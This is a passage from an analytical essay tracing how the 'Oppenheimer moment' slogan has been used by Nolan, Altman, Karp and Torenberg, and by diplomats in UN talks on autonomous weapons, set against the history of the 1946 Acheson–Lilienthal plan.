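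Nolan had made the same point to WIRED in June, before the slogan spread. The FPS Review's *Christopher Nolan Thinks People Are Going to Blame AI for Everything* quotes him: "I identify the danger as the abdication of responsibility." In Looper's *Christopher Nolan Argues That AI Could Be A Powerful Tool For Filmmakers*, he insists that AI is a tool and that there will be "huge problems" if people give it the status of a human being, as the law once did with corporations. He was also scornful of the sudden alarm, and Okazawa (2023), in *Christopher Nolan "Optimistic" About the Future of AI in Filmmaking*, quotes his complaint that few journalists had bothered with AI until a chatbot could write for a local newspaper.

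So Nolan was more afraid that companies would describe their products as beyond human control, and so avoid blame for them, than that a machine would actually escape control. Comparing AI to the bomb can help companies do this, because no one seems responsible for a technology that sounds like a force of nature.

Oppenheimer is also an odd choice for a lesson in scientists' responsibility. In the script, he tells Edward Teller that building the bomb gives scientists no more "right or responsibility" than anyone else to decide its use, and the real Oppenheimer thought much the same. Nolan's view is closer to that of the Federation of American Scientists, which some of Oppenheimer's colleagues founded in November 1945. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) still describes scientists as having an ethical obligation over how people apply the "technological fruits" of their work.

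The remark has since lost some of its meaning as people have repeated it. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by TechRadar in July, presents it in the headline as "putting into perspective the scale of change AI will bring". The headline leaves out accountability, which Nolan had been talking about.

### Altman's complaint about the film

Sam Altman, whom New York Magazine would soon compare with Oppenheimer, reacted to the film very differently. He wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". He added, in the full post reproduced by LatestLY, that *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had managed to inspire start-up founders in this way. Elon Musk replied, "Indeed."

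People made fun of Altman. *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, describes the film as being about someone who builds an immensely destructive weapon, watches the world sink into paranoia and is then hounded for it. But *The Social Network* is not flattering either, and Altman may be right that an unflattering film can still draw people into a field. He was running the best-known AI company, yet he wrote about recruitment and did not mention AI or what its makers might learn from the story.

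### Karp's case for AI weapons

Four days after the film opened, Alex Karp published the essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) in the New York Times. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to American and allied military and intelligence agencies. He quotes the whole "technically sweet" passage, including the part Hinton used to leave out. He takes it as a sign of Oppenheimer's "bias toward action and inquiry", though Oppenheimer said this while defending himself at his security hearing.

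Karp thinks computing now faces a similar choice, between restraining advanced AI and letting research go on. He grants that the fears are "not unjustified" and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software is risky. But he argues that America's adversaries will not stop to debate, so America will fall behind if it stops. He draws on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who held that the power to hurt is bargaining power, to argue that a country will negotiate badly without the means to use force and a credible threat to use it. Karp therefore wants engineers to work with the military, and he criticises those who will improve online advertising but will not write software for the US Marines. He does want some limits on AI, such as barriers to it connecting itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He ends with the 1939 letter in which Einstein, with Leo Szilard's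 help, urged President Roosevelt to act quickly on atomic weapons.

He acknowledges that Palantir, which sells software that helps armed forces select targets, "has a stake in this debate". He adds that the company's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". They may be, but Palantir would gain if his argument were accepted, whether or not it was right.

The best reply to Karp uses his own example. Einstein and Szilard feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Common Dreams makes this point in arguing against a new Manhattan Project for AI. It notes that the scientists carried on after the German threat had largely subsided, and it rejects the idea that safety lies in outpacing rivals. Karp could answer that nobody knew in 1939 that Germany would fail. That is a good reason to have started the project, but it doesn't help decide when to stop, and Karp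 offers no test for that. Szilard did change his mind, as his petition shows.

Deterrence is another difficulty. Karp quotes Schelling's remark that violence has to be anticipated to coerce anyone, yet he describes AI's capabilities as "far less visible" than the bomb's. Hiroshima showed every government what the weapon could do. A rival who cannot see what software can do has less reason to fear it and no easy way to confirm that the other side has held back, which could make an arms race harder to end. The Nation (2025) accused Karp of supporting a new global arms race. He would probably not have denied it, since he had written in 2023 that such a race "has begun".

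### Torenberg's case for state control

Erik Torenberg, of the venture capital firm a16z, published his version in March 2026, during a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He writes that the government wanted access to Anthropic's AI for military use and that the company was reluctant to give it, but he does not say which uses Anthropic objected to. The dispute escalated the day before the American-Israeli war with Iran began.

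Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, begins with the Truman scene and observes that everyone in it assumes the government will decide how to use the bomb. He then imagines an alternative mid-1945 in which an invasion of Japan is coming, but the only atomic bombs belong to the "McBombalds Corporation", a private company that sells fast food and weapons. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offers Truman either a public demonstration over an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. The company keeps its own arsenal and can turn that switch off.

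If AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, Torenberg says, Americans now live in that world. He admits that the right response to McBombalds is not obvious, and that the US government will not always be the most responsible owner of a technology. But he argues that someone will hold this power, so anyone who objects to the government having it must explain who else deserves it.

Torenberg's firm also has a financial interest. Its funds have backed OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Anduril, which makes weapons. Both could gain if the government turns away from suppliers that set conditions. Karp discloses his interest as part of his argument, while Torenberg's post has only the firm's standard disclaimers below it.

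He is right that a private company with an unrestricted arsenal and a veto over the elected government would be alarming. But McBombalds owns the only bombs in existence, while Anthropic has rivals from whom the government can buy. A supplier does not control the armed forces by refusing some uses of its product. Torenberg's case would be much stronger if one company pulled so far ahead that the government had no alternative. Without knowing what Anthropic refused, a reader also cannot tell whether its conditions resemble a switch that disarms a bomb over a city or are far more modest.

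Giving the power to the state also doesn't settle who in the state should hold it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Americans still disagree, even about the bomb, over the arrangement that Torenberg treats as natural.

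He also gives his fictional Oppenheimer a position that the real one rejected. In 1945 the real Oppenheimer dismissed the idea of a demonstration and left the decision to statesmen, so on that point he would have sided with Torenberg against McBombalds.

### AI and the bomb

All these arguments depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons in some important way. Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, writes that this comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others. In 2024, a commission on relations with China recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons also finds many people comparing AI developers with Oppenheimer.

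She thinks the comparison usefully shows how dangerous it is to give one person enormous responsibility. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people, much as a president can decide alone to launch a missile.

Nuclear weapons and AI would cause harm differently, however. A launched missile can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of one order. The danger from releasing an AI model comes later, if other people use it to develop a biological weapon or attack essential infrastructure. No government has ever offered the public an atomic bomb to use and improve, and Gibbons quotes two experts writing in Foreign Affairs who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of an AI model.

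AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) grants that AI could shape world security as much as the bomb did, but says it is too late for governments to monopolise its development. The US government owned the Manhattan Project from the start, whereas today's governments have to buy, regulate or seize what private companies have built.

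AI also has far more uses than a bomb. The same model can help a student, write software and find a way into a hospital's computers, so keeping it from the public would mean giving up a great deal that people want. Nuclear inspection would be hard to copy because it depends on materials that are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with suitable computers can copy and run a model once its files are public. Supporters of inspection can point out that training the most powerful models still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for regulating how those models are built than for controlling them after release.

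*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls it "misleadingly simple" to equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. It suggests nuclear winter, the slow global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a better image. It also warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the nuclear arms race. Karp's essay shows how that might happen, since he starts from the resemblance between AI and the bomb and concludes that America must not be the one to hesitate.

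## The "Oppenheimer moment" in talks on autonomous weapons

Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called for limits on autonomous weapons at a conference in Vienna on 29 April 2024, nine months after Karp had used the same slogan to argue for AI weapons. "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," Schallenberg said. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. He wanted states to agree on rules before such weapons spread. In November 2026, states agreed to continue talks until 2028.

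### The Vienna conference

The Austrian foreign ministry held the two-day conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in the Hofburg Palace. In its announcement, which Sharing4Good reposted, the ministry predicted that AI in weapons would "fundamentally transform armed conflicts". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 144 states and more than 1,000 participants, and called the conference the biggest gathering on the subject outside the UN. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the foreign ministers who spoke came from Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. None of these countries is a major military power.

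According to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, Schallenberg said that technology was racing ahead while politics lagged behind, and that the "preventative window" for action was closing. He used "Oppenheimer moment" to make this point about time, whereas Nolan had used it to talk about who should take the blame for what AI does.

Austria repeated the phrase in its summary as chair, so it was evidently a prepared message. In the summary, quoted in SpaceWar's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024), Austria blames "geopolitical tensions" for pushing a scientific breakthrough down a dangerous path, which fairly describes 1945. The wire report attributes these words to "a global conference", but Austria wrote them, and a state could attend without endorsing them. The closing statement in Dawn's *Vienna conference urges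 regulation of AI weapons* commits its supporters to work "with urgency" for an international legal instrument.

It is unclear whether anyone in the weapons talks, such as the Austrian disarmament diplomat Alexander Kmentt, had used the phrase before Vienna.

### What supporters want, and who objects

Supporters of a treaty usually want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has promoted this approach since 2021, would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons designed to attack people. It would restrict others to certain kinds of target, limit how long they operate and over how wide an area, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. Austria took a similar position in its Vienna summary.

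The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. Supporters of new rules argue that those laws were written for human judgement and do not specify how much of it a commander may hand over to software. They also fear that nobody will be held responsible for a wrongful killing.

The main military powers object in different ways. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on military AI that more than fifty states have endorsed. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. Russia says existing law is enough, and India has called a treaty premature. Shortly before the November 2026 talks, Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*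 (2026) named those three and Israel as the states blocking binding rules. China says it favours a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition is so narrow that few armed forces would want a weapon that met it. One criterion is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

The opponents are right that a commander who releases a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law. But if the law is as clear as they claim, they should have little reason to resist writing down how it applies to these weapons. Their reluctance suggests that they want to keep their options open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Russia and the United States as wanting "a freer hand".

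### Votes in New York

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject there since 2017. CCW decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. *Vienna Conference*, published by the British advocacy group Article 36, describes the CCW talks as being in "political deadlock" and presents the Vienna conference as a chance to make progress outside them.

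The UN General Assembly offers another route because it votes by majority. States vote in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
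| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The committee voted again in October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in these totals mean little, because they partly depend on which delegations are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase between the two votes in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only in the full Assembly.

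Support for a treaty is also weaker than the votes suggest. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a government can vote for more discussion while opposing binding rules, as the United States did in 2023. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every state for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to United Nations records. In 2025 the Assembly went a little further and called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) puts it.

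### A night of drafting in Geneva

The expert group's 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was then to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

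António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. He asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

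Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
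| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The words Guterres had asked for disappeared in the last round, along with "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. But in his account of the final night, he names only Russia as having refused the 2 a.m. text. Reuters also attributes the weaker outcome to Russia. Løvold says the United States had helped water down earlier drafts, but the evidence that it blocked the final one is weaker.

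Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might fall short. She has a point, since the new mandate covers an instrument rather than only its elements. A diplomat told Reuters that a binding protocol "remains a possibility". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision put the problem off for two more years. Fihn's view seems stronger because the consensus rule has not changed, so a state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

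Løvold concludes that states which want rules must look outside the CCW. Willing states did this when they wrote their own treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would be quicker, but it would probably leave out the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

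### The slogan's influence

Oppenheimer's name brought publicity to the Vienna conference. The Bloomberg report *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024) has Schallenberg's phrase in its headline. By November 2026 the phrase seems to have faded from the talks. Neither the Associated Press report nor Løvold's long account of the review conference mentions Oppenheimer. Schallenberg's less quotable remark about technology and politics has lasted better. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press much the same thing in Geneva: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

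No change in any state's position can be traced to the phrase. The expert group had existed for seven years when Schallenberg spoke, and the Assembly had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons four months earlier. A paper from the CCW expert group (United Nations, 2024) cites the Austrian summary of the conference, but only in a footnote, next to the communiqué of a West African meeting on the same subject.

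### Oppenheimer's plan for control

Oppenheimer's own attempt at international control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, came only after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to draft a policy on atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority in Tennessee. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among the five. He taught the others the physics they needed and supplied the report's central idea.

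The consultants did not think inspectors could police rival countries that each ran their own atomic industry. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. The consultants proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that made dangerous material. Countries would keep only the safer work, such as medical research. Any government caught mining uranium or building such a plant would have no innocent explanation, and other governments would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

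President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Oppenheimer later said that this was when he gave up hope. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

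Baruch's terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines and factories. The lopsided vote made no difference because the plan needed Soviet agreement and did not get it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are in a similar position, since they win large majorities in New York but face a veto in Geneva.

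### Cheap weapons and scarce uranium

The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy relied on the scarcity of bomb material, but autonomous weapons don't require any material that is comparably scarce. A small attack drone uses motors, cameras and chips sold for civilian purposes, and its software for recognising vehicles can come from the same research as software for driverless cars. A drone flown by a person and one that picks its own targets may look identical, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update, so an inspector would learn little about how drones choose targets by counting them.

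For this reason most proposals concern how armed forces design and use these weapons. The CCW's members set a precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. That ban has largely held. Autonomy will be harder to give up because it is more useful than blinding lasers. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have worked on drones that can finish an attack alone, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

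Autonomous weapons should be easier to control than the atomic bomb in one respect. A country that hid a few atomic bombs from inspectors could destroy several cities, so a nuclear agreement had to detect almost every violation. A single small drone kills few people, and the gravest danger comes from very large numbers of them. A treaty that some states broke could therefore still save many lives if it kept others from buying such weapons by the thousand.

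### Before or after Trinity

Schallenberg's closing "window" implies that the weapon does not yet exist, or at least that there is still time to prevent its use. For autonomous weapons, this was already doubtful in 2024. An AFP article in Arab News states that countries are developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Associated Press more cautiously cites activists who say that such drones have struck in a few instances but are not yet widespread. Some of the systems in the news are not autonomous weapons. In the Bloomberg article that TechCentral (2024) carried during the Vienna conference, the software used in Ukraine and Gaza helps planners decide whether to strike, so a person still makes the decision. Yet since the 1980s, some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own.

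Autonomous weapons had no single first test, like Trinity, that made the change obvious to everyone. If the present has to be compared to a date in Oppenheimer's life, 1946 fits better than the months before Trinity, because autonomous weapons have already been used, few countries rely on them, and governments are still arguing about how to control them. Diplomats who invoke Oppenheimer may not welcome that comparison, since the 1946 talks on international control of atomic weapons failed.

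Before Trinity, Oppenheimer did little of what Schallenberg was asking for, because he thought the use of the bomb was a matter for statesmen. Niels Bohr tried harder than any other physicist to address the bomb's dangers before it was built. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. That September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians.
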